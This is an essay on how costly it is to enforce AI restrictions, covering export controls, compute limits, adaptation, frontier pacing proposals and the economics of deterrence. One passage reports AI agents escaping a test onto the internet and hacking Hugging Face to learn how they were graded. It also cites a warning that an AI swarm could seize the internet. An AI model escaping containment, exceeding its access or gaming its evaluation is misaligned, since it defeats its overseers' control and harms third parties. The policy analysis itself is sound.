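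The legal basis may not hold either. The Commerce Department often sends private letters to stop particular chip sales, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the breadth of the letter to Anthropic as unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also describes the extension of export controls to models, and to access to them, as unprecedented. A person who sends a question to Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The department has in the past treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and a company sued over the point on 23 June. A chip that crosses a border is clearly an export, which is an advantage of controlling hardware, even though the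 letter to Anthropic worked faster than any chip rule could.

### Algorithms are harder to watch than chips

All of these plans leave some chips outside the authorities' control, whether because smugglers moved them, a state hid them or the rules allowed them. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) gives the most serious objection to relying on chips, which is that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor and prevent than the purchase of compute, so uncontrolled compute becomes more and more powerful as algorithms improve. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, though he wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and he generally favours being able to restrain AI.

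His arithmetic uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Suppose the leading developers pause, and a hidden project with a fraction s of their compute continues with access to the best algorithms. If the halving time is h, the project catches up with the paused frontier after

T = h × log₂(1/s)

With a tenth of the leaders' compute, the project would need a little over two years to catch up, and with a hundredth, about four and a half. The 95% range for the estimated halving time is 5 to 14 months, which means the project with a hundredth of the compute would need between just under three years and nearly eight.

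The formula also helps to judge the MIRI limit. At the upper end of Barnett's range, a frontier run uses 100,000 chips. An unmonitored cluster of 16 such chips has about a six-thousandth of that compute and would need a little over eight years to catch up, assuming it could train for as long as the original developer did. It would need about six years to catch up with a 10,000-chip run. The real delay could be longer, because these figures ignore the practical difficulty of training a large model on so few chips. A strict limit on unmonitored clusters therefore delays catch-up much longer than a limit that leaves a tenth of the world's compute unmonitored, but it does not prevent it permanently.

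Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement within one country. Governments already forbid some research, such as work on chemical weapons, and a serious law with serious penalties deters most people. He thinks the hard case is two rival states that do not trust each other. The United States might be confident that China was not building a new data centre, since it could see one, but it would be much harder to rule out a secret team improving algorithms on hidden chips. The authorities would need a surveillance system to be highly confident that no such project existed anywhere, and he calls that system "extremely scary in itself", much more so than the one needed to control chips. Hodak's objection to a training ban is therefore stronger against a ban on research than against the control of chips.

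A pause that took away most of the chips would probably slow algorithmic progress too, as Carlsmith points out, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. AI systems that do research could instead speed it up. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, proposes limiting how much compute AI companies may use for internal research. That would use the control of chips to slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. Inspectors would then have to tell a company's experiments apart from its ordinary work for customers, which requires a closer look at the chips than counting them does.

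Scher and colleagues would monitor AI researchers through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors at the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows would also look for unapproved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. A state could monitor tens of thousands of people, but those people have private lives, and their number would grow if training became cheap enough for many more people to experiment.

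The remaining reply is to tighten the limits on chips as algorithms improve, which Carlsmith thinks negotiators could write into an agreement from the start. This keeps the restriction effective for longer but brings more and smaller sites under inspection. Costs would still rise, as the critics predict, and the aim is to delay the point at which they become intolerable. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years, and possibly for much longer, that nobody was building a catastrophic system. He considers the spread of better algorithms a serious and perhaps fatal barrier to a pause lasting decades.

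## The view that restriction can only buy time

Some people agree with the critics about old abilities and with supporters of chip control about new ones. They expect every dangerous ability to spread eventually, whatever governments do. But only a few companies can build the most advanced models, so governments can restrict those for a while, giving society time to prepare. Enforcement need not keep growing if governments drop each restriction before it becomes too expensive.

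### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner, who uses a story about uranium to explain why she expects permanent bans to fail, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". For a limited time, only the leading companies' models have a dangerous ability, so other people can see what criminals will soon be able to do. The buffer ends when widely available models have the same ability.

Toner would lengthen the buffer at both ends. Limited restrictions can delay its end, for example if companies keep new models private and open equivalents appear only months or years later. Better forecasting can make it start earlier. AI companies already run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. When OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already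 started.

Temporary restrictions are cheaper to enforce than permanent bans because they keep expiring for older abilities. Suppose regulators restrict each ability for two years. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, the compute needed to reach an ability falls to a ninth over those two years, so enforcers can ignore anyone with less than a ninth of the first developer's compute. At the fastest rate, it falls to 1/3,600, and two years would be far too long. The calculation assumes that nobody publishes or steals the weights in the meantime.

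Toner would use the time for measures that often have nothing to do with AI. Against cyberattacks, she suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, and getting the best models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents. Against biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work on many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch.

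She also doubts that the buffer will always be long enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil, she does not "particularly like our chances". Even a single threat could defeat the plan. If somebody discovered a technique that suddenly made models already on people's computers much better at hacking, there would be no buffer.

### Adapting society instead of the models

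*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that "capability-modifying interventions" become less feasible as AI development gets cheaper. These are measures that affect which AI abilities exist or who can get them, such as training a model to refuse requests or withholding its weights. By one estimate, GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in compute in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule about an absolute level of ability would therefore apply to smaller and smaller developers, and perhaps eventually to individual citizens. Bernardi and colleagues think rules about relative performance, which Toner would call frontier targets, may stay more feasible.

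Their alternative is adaptation, which means reducing the harm a given ability does once it has spread to a given extent. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private, and less likely to succeed by training its staff and letting only a few of them open sensitive files. It can also reduce the damage from a successful break-in by keeping some false documents among the real ones. The company can do all of this without knowing which model the criminal used or how many other people have it.

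Enforcing adaptation measures is a burden too. To counter election manipulation, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social media companies verify that their users are human, which would take some privacy from everyone with an account. Somebody also has to check that the firms that make DNA follow screening rules. But the number of those firms depends on the price of making DNA, so cheaper AI does not make the rules harder to enforce.

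Kapoor and Narayanan, who predicted that chip controls would escalate to release licences, propose resilience instead. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that governments did not restrict access to computers when worms did billions of dollars in damage across the early internet. Software companies paid people to report bugs, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching. Tools that find vulnerabilities at a scale no human can match have been free for years, and defenders had an advantage in using them because they have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines.

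They apply the same reasoning to biology. An attacker with good instructions still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan think restriction delays the spread of an AI capability by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely. Few hospitals could replace their computer systems in that time, so they think that work has to start before the capability appears. They say it would be far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, which is plausible, but they don't estimate the cost of either.

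Restricting a model can also slow defenders. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more GPUs, and control the software under attack, so they gain the most from wide access to strong models. He would make closed models with advanced hacking skills widely available and monitor them for abuse. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to a few partners was a compromise that gave some defenders a head start. But the schools, hospitals and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about most are probably the last to get such access.

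A hard test of the cyber version of this argument came in October 2026, with a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people named "Black October" (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). The Wall Street Journal reported that emergency responders were under strain, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working, since more people and resources were going into patching. He expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. It's too early to count this as a success for resilience, because a disclosure helps only the organisations that install the patch.

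Governments have done little to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and private bodies, whereas the US executive can restrict an AI company by itself. If nobody uses the time a restriction buys, it only postpones the harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging a release partly by how much harm society can absorb at the time, so the same model could be too dangerous to publish in one year and acceptable in another. A regulator who followed that advice in an unprepared country would have to keep extending the restriction, and would face the growing costs that the critics describe.

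### Where preparation does not help

All of this assumes that preparation can reduce the harm to something people can live with. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but an engineered pandemic might still kill millions despite vaccines and masks. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a credible concern. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply works as long as the physical steps of an attack stay difficult. If AI or cheaper laboratory equipment made those steps easy too, the world would be close to Bostrom's scenario in which a bomb can be made from glass and a battery, and delay would only postpone the disaster.

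The buffer does not apply to the risk of losing control of the AI itself. The danger of misuse grows as the ability spreads, so a few careful companies can hold the ability for a while without much risk. But a model that acts against its developer's wishes is dangerous as soon as it exists, possibly on the developer's own servers before any release. Toner leaves loss of control out of her argument because humanity has long experience with new tools in bad hands, but none with machines smarter than people.

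*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes an early example from 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was grading them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He has a commercial interest in how people respond to such warnings, but his proposal would also slow down his own company.

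To prepare for this danger, people need the extra time before the model exists, so the proposals of late 2026 aim to slow frontier development itself.

### Rules for a handful of firms

In 2023, Amodei thought a proposed pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. By September 2026 he believed that spending an extra year or two on making AI behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk. He still rejects an outright halt, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

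Instead he proposes a law with a "speed limit". A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent AI models from building successive generations of models without people understanding or taking part. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

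On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, nobody can estimate the enforcement cost. Amodei's version is more definite. Parekh (2026) reports in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that under it the government could block even an internal training run.

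The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has worked out in more detail what enforcers would do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish totals that an independent auditor verifies. A cap, for example 15% of compute, would then limit capability work. Larsen and Dean admit that many jobs are borderline. An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), avoids part of this problem by requiring companies to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and publish nearly all the resulting code and findings. A company would gain little from disguising capability research as safety research if its competitors could read it.

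Hodak's "exhaustive surveillance state" is a poor description of rules like these. Auditors would see much of these companies' confidential work, but there are only a few such companies, and the audits would not cover anyone's home computer.

### How much time a slowdown buys

The AI Futures Project supports the waiting period but thinks it is much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept in place throughout, would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Anthropic's six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are medians from the group's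 own model, with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability work would gain about a year. They still call that "most likely insufficient" and want governments to use the year to set up a more lasting system.

Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he wants an international agreement. Parekh reports that Amodei himself puts the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

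A domestic slowdown is less risky than that lead suggests, for two reasons. Lifland and colleagues point out that it would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil or steal from. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the lead that matters is in compute, where the United States has about nine times as much as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could give up some of that speed for safety and still keep pace. This argument depends on export controls holding and on companies protecting their secrets, which Parrack says they are not on track to do against a determined state.

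Even if Parrack is right that the United States has room to slow down, the cost of enforcing a slowdown depends on how long it lasts. Carlsmith's catch-up formula gives a rough estimate. If the frontier stood still and the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, a developer would need about a third of the leaders' compute to catch up after one year, and about a 180th after five. If the frontier slowed without stopping, fewer developers would catch up, but their number would still grow over time. If Amodei is right that a year or two is enough, enforcers could watch a handful of firms and then stop. If Lifland is right, they would need something like MIRI's treaty, which he names as one of the deals worth negotiating, and would have to inspect smaller and smaller sites for as long as it lasted.

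## What the economics of law enforcement predicts

The authorities can enforce most laws without watching everybody. Tax offices audit a small share of returns, and most people pay anyway because cheating isn't worth the risk. The argument for ever-growing surveillance assumes that AI restrictions are different, and that the authorities must watch everybody because one violator they miss could cause a disaster. Economists have worked out when the threat of punishment is enough, and the same theory gives a way to estimate how fast enforcement costs grow when it isn't.

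Jeremy Bentham set out the basic idea of the economics of law enforcement in 1789, but economists mostly neglected it until Gary Becker's 1968 article, which the National Bureau of Economic Research reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker treats offenders as people who compare an offence with the other things they could do with their time, and asks how many offences a society should permit. *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) surveys the large literature that followed, and the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) is a shorter version.

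### When a threat is enough

Suppose a violation brings a gain g, the authorities discover it with probability p, and the sanction is then F. Someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk will obey the rule if

pF ≥ g

The lowest detection probability that deters a violation is p = g/F, where g is the violator's gain and F is the fine. A company that would gain $1 million by breaking a rule, and pay a $50 million fine if caught, obeys once it puts the chance of discovery at 2%. If the fine were only $5 million, inspectors would have to catch one violator in five to deter it.

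Inspectors cost money, whereas a fine only moves money from the violator to the state, so it is cheaper to inspect rarely and fine heavily. Polinsky and Shavell point out that whenever a fine is below the maximum, the state can raise it, lower the probability of detection to match, and save on inspection without weakening deterrence. They also find that the best policy leaves some people undeterred, because catching the last few costs more than the harm their offences cause. For ordinary offences, then, trying to watch everybody would be wasteful.

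Two complications push the required p back up. One is error. If inspectors wrongly clear a share e₁ of the guilty people they examine, and wrongly convict a share e₂ of the innocent, the condition becomes

(1 − e₁ − e₂)pF ≥ g

Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence because a company may be punished even if it obeys. With error rates of 20% and 10%, the company in the example needs a detection probability of almost 3% instead of 2%. Enforcement of rules about AI research could easily have similar error rates. Larsen and Dean, who want to cap the share of compute that goes to capability work, admit that many computing jobs are borderline.

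The state also can't use its heaviest sanction for everything. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper who must decide whether to kill the victim as well. If kidnapping alone already brings the maximum sentence, the law gives the kidnapper no reason to spare the victim. If a treaty punished the owner of 17 unregistered chips as harshly as the owner of 10,000, someone who already had 17 would have little reason to stop buying.

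### What falling prices do to the condition

A forbidden AI project might be worth $10 million to whoever completed it and carry a $50 million sanction. While training costs $12 million, nobody would attempt the project even if it were legal. Once the cost falls to $9 million, the net gain is $1 million, and deterrence requires a 2% chance of detection.

If the cost falls threefold a year, in line with the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, the project costs $3 million after one year. The gain is then $7 million, and the required probability is 14%. After another year the required probability is 18%. Further price falls raise the gain and the required probability only slightly, because the gain can never exceed $10 million and the probability can never exceed 20%.

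The effect on the number of parties, N, lasts much longer. Perhaps a few hundred organisations would put $9 million into an illegal project, but millions of households could afford one that cost $10,000. If inspectors have to examine 20% of the parties able to break the rule each year, they must carry out two inspections when there are ten such parties and 200,000 when there are a million.

The cost of punishment need not grow in the same way. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, separate the fixed costs of enforcement from the variable ones, which rise with the number of people who commit harmful acts. Investigations and trials are mostly variable costs. If the threat of punishment keeps violations rare, there are few cases to investigate and try, however many people could have violated the rule.

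### Some violators cannot pay, and some do not care

High sanctions can replace inspection only if violators can pay them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that a person with assets of $30,000 who risks a liability of $100,000 will behave as if the liability were $30,000. Such people take too little care and engage in too many risky activities, and below some level of wealth they take no care at all. Firms can have the same problem, as in Shavell's example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

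In the example above, suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets could gain $9 million from the project. Even if inspectors were certain to discover it, no fine could deter the start-up, since the most it could lose is $2 million. The largest AI companies have plenty to lose, but each fall in price lets poorer parties carry out such projects. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish violators who cannot pay from violators whom nobody can find, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. Cheaper AI is likely to produce more of both kinds of violator.

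Shavell considers several remedies:

- The state can require liability insurance. The insurer then has a reason to check how careful its customers are, but if it can't observe their care, insurance makes them more careless. An insurer could probably verify that an AI developer locks up its chips, but not what its researchers intend.
- It can require a minimum level of assets. Shavell's own objection is that a requirement of, say, $2 million would shut out some chemical companies that were willing to pay for the expected harm from their plants, about $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, repeats the warning. In AI, such a rule would exclude universities and small companies, so the cost would take the form of lost lawful use.
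- It can extend liability to richer parties who have some control over the violator, such as a parent company.
- It can regulate safety directly, or threaten prison.

Punishing a dangerous act instead of the harm it causes also lets a smaller sanction deter it. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of fining a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank, whether or not the tank leaks. Suppose an unapproved training run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion of damage. Fining every such run $10 million would deter developers as much as imposing a $10 billion fine only after a disaster, and many developers could not pay the larger fine. Proposed bans on unapproved training already take this approach.

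Prison can deter people whom fines cannot, but its deterrent effect is limited too. Polinsky and Shavell note that the first years may be the worst, because of the brutality of prison and the stigma of having been there, and that people care less about years far in the future, so a forty-year sentence is less than twice as frightening as a twenty-year one. A few people would not be deterred by any sentence. Bostrom estimates that one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. A government that runs a secret project on its own territory has no reason to fear another country's courts, though it may fear sanctions or an attack.

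### When missing one violator is a disaster

Harsh penalties with a low chance of detection are useless against people whom no threat can deter. The authorities have to find these people in time to stop them. A simple model shows how the cost of doing so grows.

Suppose N parties are able to break the rule and a share s of them will try once a year whatever the punishment. The authorities don't know who these are, so they spend the same amount x on watching every party. Spending more raises the chance of discovery, but with diminishing returns:

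p = 1 − e^(−x/a)

Here a is a sum of money that measures how hard violations are to find. Spending a on a party gives a 63% chance of discovering its violation, and spending another a discovers 63% of what the first spending missed. The expected number of undetected violations each year is the number of attempts times the chance that each escapes, Ns × e^(−x/a). If society will tolerate at most B of these, then the authorities must spend

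x = a × ln(Ns/B)

on each party, and the total cost is

N × a × ln(Ns/B)

The formula applies only when Ns is larger than B. Otherwise there are so few attempts that the authorities could ignore them all.

For illustration, a is $10,000, s is 1%, and B is 0.01, which means one undetected violation a century. The last column loosens B to one undetected violation a year.

| Parties able to break the rule | Detection probability needed | Spending per party | Total cost | Total cost if B = 1 |
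|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | $23,000 | $230,000 | Nothing |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | $69,000 | $69 million | $23 million |
| 1 million | 99.9999% | $138,000 | $138 billion | $92 billion |

The total cost rises 600,000-fold from the top row to the bottom. The number of parties accounts for a factor of 100,000, and stricter checking of each party for a factor of only six. Spending per party grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of N. Each time the number of parties rises tenfold, the authorities have to cut the share of violations they miss to a tenth of what it was, which costs another $23,000 per party. Under these assumptions, enforcement cost scales with diffusion almost entirely because more parties can break the rule.

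If each model counted as one party, the cost of enforcing the European Union's fixed threshold would rise from $1 million in April 2025 to $8.4 million at the end of 2028 under Kumar and Manning's median forecast. The cost of enforcing a threshold that moves with the frontier would stay at around $400,000.

Tolerating some failures saves a larger share of the enforcement cost when fewer parties can break the rule. Each tenfold increase in B saves $23,000 per party. With a million parties, accepting one undetected violation a year instead of one a century cuts the cost by a third, and accepting a thousand a year still leaves a cost of $23 billion. The cost falls to zero only when B reaches 10,000, the number of attempts, which means the authorities have stopped enforcing the rule. With a thousand parties, accepting one violation a year instead of one a century cuts the cost by two-thirds.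 A government that accepts occasional failures therefore gains the most from restricting a capability early, while few parties have it.

Lowering the undeterrable share s greatly delays the need for monitoring, but the cost is still large once monitoring is needed. If s is Bostrom's one in a million instead of 1%, the model requires no monitoring until 10,000 parties can break the rule. With a million parties, it requires $46 billion a year.

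#### Where the model is too kind, and where it is too harsh

The model assumes that any violation can be found with enough money, but a well-hidden site that escapes one search will probably escape the next. Suppose that 1% of violations are undetectable at any price. With the same s and B, the target becomes impossible to meet once more than 100 parties can break the rule. With a million parties, about 100 violations a year would go undetected whatever the budget. This comes close to the critics' prediction that the authorities would spend more and still miss more.

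The model also assumes that *a* stays constant as *N* grows. If newcomers are harder to find than the original violators, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect of small computing sites, *a* rises with *N*. If *a* were $100,000, watching a million parties would cost $1.4 trillion.

But a can also fall. Becker notes that technologies such as fingerprinting, wiretapping and computers make the same level of police work cheaper. One inspection can also help enforce several rules. Polinsky and Shavell describe a roadside officer who may catch litterers as well as speeding drivers. Similarly, an inspector counting chips might notice an unapproved training run. Advance information would save even more than better inspection. If the authorities already knew which 1% of a million parties were undeterrable, they could watch only those 10,000, for $1.4 billion. Without that knowledge, they would also be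 watching 990,000 parties who would never have broken the rule, and those parties would bear most of the loss of privacy.

### Gatekeepers

The cheapest way to reduce N is to regulate someone other than the potential violators. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that others commit and mainly benefit from, but that they could prevent. For example, accountants and lawyers can be responsible for their clients' frauds, and legislators had proposed penalties for employers who hired illegal immigrants. The law could create such gatekeepers at chokepoints in the AI supply chain. If every violator had to buy from one of ten companies, the authorities would need to watch only those ten, for $230,000 a year in the model, however many customers the companies had.

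Ten large companies also have plenty of assets, reputations and lawful businesses to protect, so high sanctions deter them well. The model's assumption that 1% of parties can't be deterred is therefore probably too pessimistic for them, and occasional checks with heavy fines might be enough.

Gatekeepers reduce the cost of enforcement only if they can recognise violators, which is often difficult. A chip maker can refuse to sell to a blacklisted company, but it can't know what a lawful buyer will train two years later. A cloud company can see more, because it knows its customers' payment details and how much compute they use. If it spent $100 checking each of a million customers, the bill would be $100 million. That bill would still grow with N, but it is less than a thousandth of what the state would spend to watch them all. When a gatekeeper can't tell its customers apart, it may have to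 turn all of them away, as Anthropic did after the order on Fable 5, and lawful users lose access too.

Violators also get around gatekeepers. They can buy second-hand chips, smuggle chips, or download a model instead of training one. If 1% of the million parties do this and the authorities can identify them, watching those 10,000 parties costs about $920 million a year. If 10% do, it costs $11.5 billion. Nearly all of the cost depends on this share rather than on the number of gatekeepers, and for published weights the share is close to 100%.

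Regulators already use large firms in this way in finance, health care and energy. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes how such firms must include inspection rights in their contracts with other companies and pressure or punish those that break the rules. Van Loo thinks this is a promising tool for regulators with little money, but that a badly designed version would create broad, unaccountable authority. A cloud company reading its customers' workloads on the state's behalf would be an example. Using gatekeepers can take most surveillance costs off the public budget without reducing the amount of surveillance.

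### Tipping a population into compliance

The probability of detection depends on how many others are breaking the rule as well as on spending, because prosecutors with fewer cases can pursue each one harder. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) summarises a paper by Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, which proves that a population can therefore have two stable states, one with many violations and one with few.

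Suppose the authorities can see who breaks a rule but can prosecute only ten cases a year. A company gains $1 million by breaking the rule and the fine is $5 million, so companies obey if the chance of prosecution is at least 20%. If 30 companies are breaking the rule, each faces a one-in-three chance, and they stop. If 60 are breaking it, each faces a one-in-six chance, so they continue and others join them. Violations spread once there are more than 50 violators, which is ten prosecutions multiplied by the fine and divided by the gain.

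A temporary effort can therefore have a permanent effect. With enough money for 15 prosecutions, the 60 violators would each face a 25% chance of prosecution and would stop, and the budget could then return to ten prosecutions. Kleiman and Kilmer also show that authorities can get the same result without extra capacity by concentrating what they have. They could announce that ten named companies will be first in line for prosecution. Those ten would face near-certain punishment for any violation, so they would comply, and prosecutors could then name ten more. Police forces use a similar method against gun violence. According to *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, it depends partly on communicating the threat directly to the people it targets.

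Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, find a related pair of stable states in environmental regulation, general compliance and general violation. A regulator with a limited budget can credibly threaten harsh penalties only if violators are few, so a run of honest mistakes could push an industry from compliance to violation. Warnings make this much less likely because the regulator doesn't have to spend resources prosecuting firms that correct their mistakes. A warning would suit an AI company that filed its chip register late, but regulators would not want to rely on one for a dangerous training run.

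Diffusion makes the compliant state more fragile. The tipping point of 50 violators is half of an industry of 100 companies, but only 5% of an industry of 1,000. If 1% of parties are undeterrable, then once more than 5,000 parties can break the rule, the undeterrable ones alone exceed the tipping point, and ordinary companies stop obeying too. Making the others comply then requires prosecutors in proportion to the number of parties. Tipping can make enforcement much cheaper for an industry of a few dozen or a few hundred firms, which describes the frontier of AI fairly well, but it does not change how costs grow in a large population.

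### Restricting something people badly want

Chip controls try to reduce supply, as drug enforcement has done for much longer. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) shows, using illegal drugs as its example, that the less demand or supply responds to price, the more it costs society to cut consumption further through enforcement.

Enforcement raises suppliers' costs, which they pass on to buyers, as Marginal Revolution's *Why the War on Drugs is hard to win* (2006) explains. If enforcement doubles the price and each 1% rise in price cuts purchases by about 2%, buyers purchase a quarter as much and spend half as much. If each 1% rise cuts purchases by only about 0.5%, the same doubling leaves them buying 71% as much and spending 41% more. That extra money pays smugglers to take risks, bribe officials and hide their goods, so enforcement funds resistance to further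 enforcement.

Demand for AI chips could be inelastic in the same way, particularly from a government that regards AI as vital to its security. An ordinary company has more choice, since it can rent computing power abroad or use a smaller model. Algorithmic progress makes the problem worse by reducing the compute needed for a given result. If smuggling doubles the price of a chip while the compute needed falls threefold a year, the result costs the same as before in less than eight months.

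Becker, Murphy and Grossman conclude that when demand and supply are fairly inelastic, a prohibition is worth enforcing only if the good's social value is negative. An earlier version, *The Economic Theory of Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2004), stresses that a social value below the private value is not enough; the use of the good must harm others by more than it benefits the user. A training run that might kill millions of people easily meets that condition. Most AI chips, though, run harmless work, so a general restriction on chips probably doesn't meet it unless the rule separates dangerous uses from the rest.

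"The Market for Illegal Goods: The Case of Drugs" finds that a tax on a legal good can reduce output more than the best enforcement of a ban, even when some producers go underground to avoid the tax. A tax on large amounts of compute would similarly discourage marginal projects without anyone having to find them. But it would not stop a rich buyer determined to build a dangerous system, so it could slow an industry but not enforce a prohibition.

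### Certainty and severity

The theory suggests replacing inspectors with heavy penalties, but the evidence on ordinary crime gives little reason to expect that to work. In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), Chalfin and McCrary reviewed about twenty years of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to good legal jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment.

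Becker noted in 1968 that people with experience of the courts believed the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity. Two studies he cites found the same pattern in state data on seven serious crimes. In his model, this means that offenders enjoy risk, at least over the range of punishments that courts were using. For long sentences, other explanations are more plausible, including that people discount the distant future. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) reports another possibility, that a small increase in a very low chance of discovery can have a large effect on behaviour because people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events.

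Tyler (2024) finds that people's beliefs about their chance of being caught often differ widely from the true chance, and that their behaviour mostly follows their beliefs. An authority can therefore deter violations through publicity, at least until violators learn how rarely it catches anyone. According to research by Keith Preble and Bryan Early, described by the Washington trade association WITA, the American office that enforces economic sanctions has limited resources and gives its larger penalties to well-known firms, especially foreign ones. It apparently does so because one famous case frightens more people than many obscure ones.

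It is hard to know how far these findings carry over to AI, because most of the evidence concerns burglars and car thieves. A company with a legal department probably comes closer than a burglar to calculating g, p and F, so severe penalties may work better on frontier developers than on criminals. The finding about legal jobs may carry over well, since a lawful alternative reduces the gain from breaking the rule. Hendrycks's proposal lets companies keep selling their existing models, which gives them a profitable business to lose and therefore a reason to obey that a total shutdown would remove.

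The evidence is less encouraging for small, scattered violators, because catching them reliably is expensive. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement*, a review of wildlife and environmental enforcement, lists the obstacles as scarce resources, difficult detection, weak political will and offenders' ingenuity in evading rules. A search for hidden chips in ordinary buildings would face all of these.

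### What one would have to measure

Applying the model to a real AI restriction requires first counting the parties able to break it. This is fairly easy for a frontier target, since few organisations own enough chips. For a fixed-capability target, the count has to include everyone who could get the hardware, rent it, or download a finished model. The count should be a forecast for each year of the restriction, because a rule that is cheap to enforce on its first day may not be by its fifth year.

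The cost of detection, a, can only be estimated through trials. A government could ask one team to hide computing clusters of different sizes and another to find them, and record how much the searchers spent and what they missed. The misses would show whether some violations stay hidden however much the searchers spend. Nobody could run such a trial on secret algorithmic research, which leaves even fewer traces than a small cluster.

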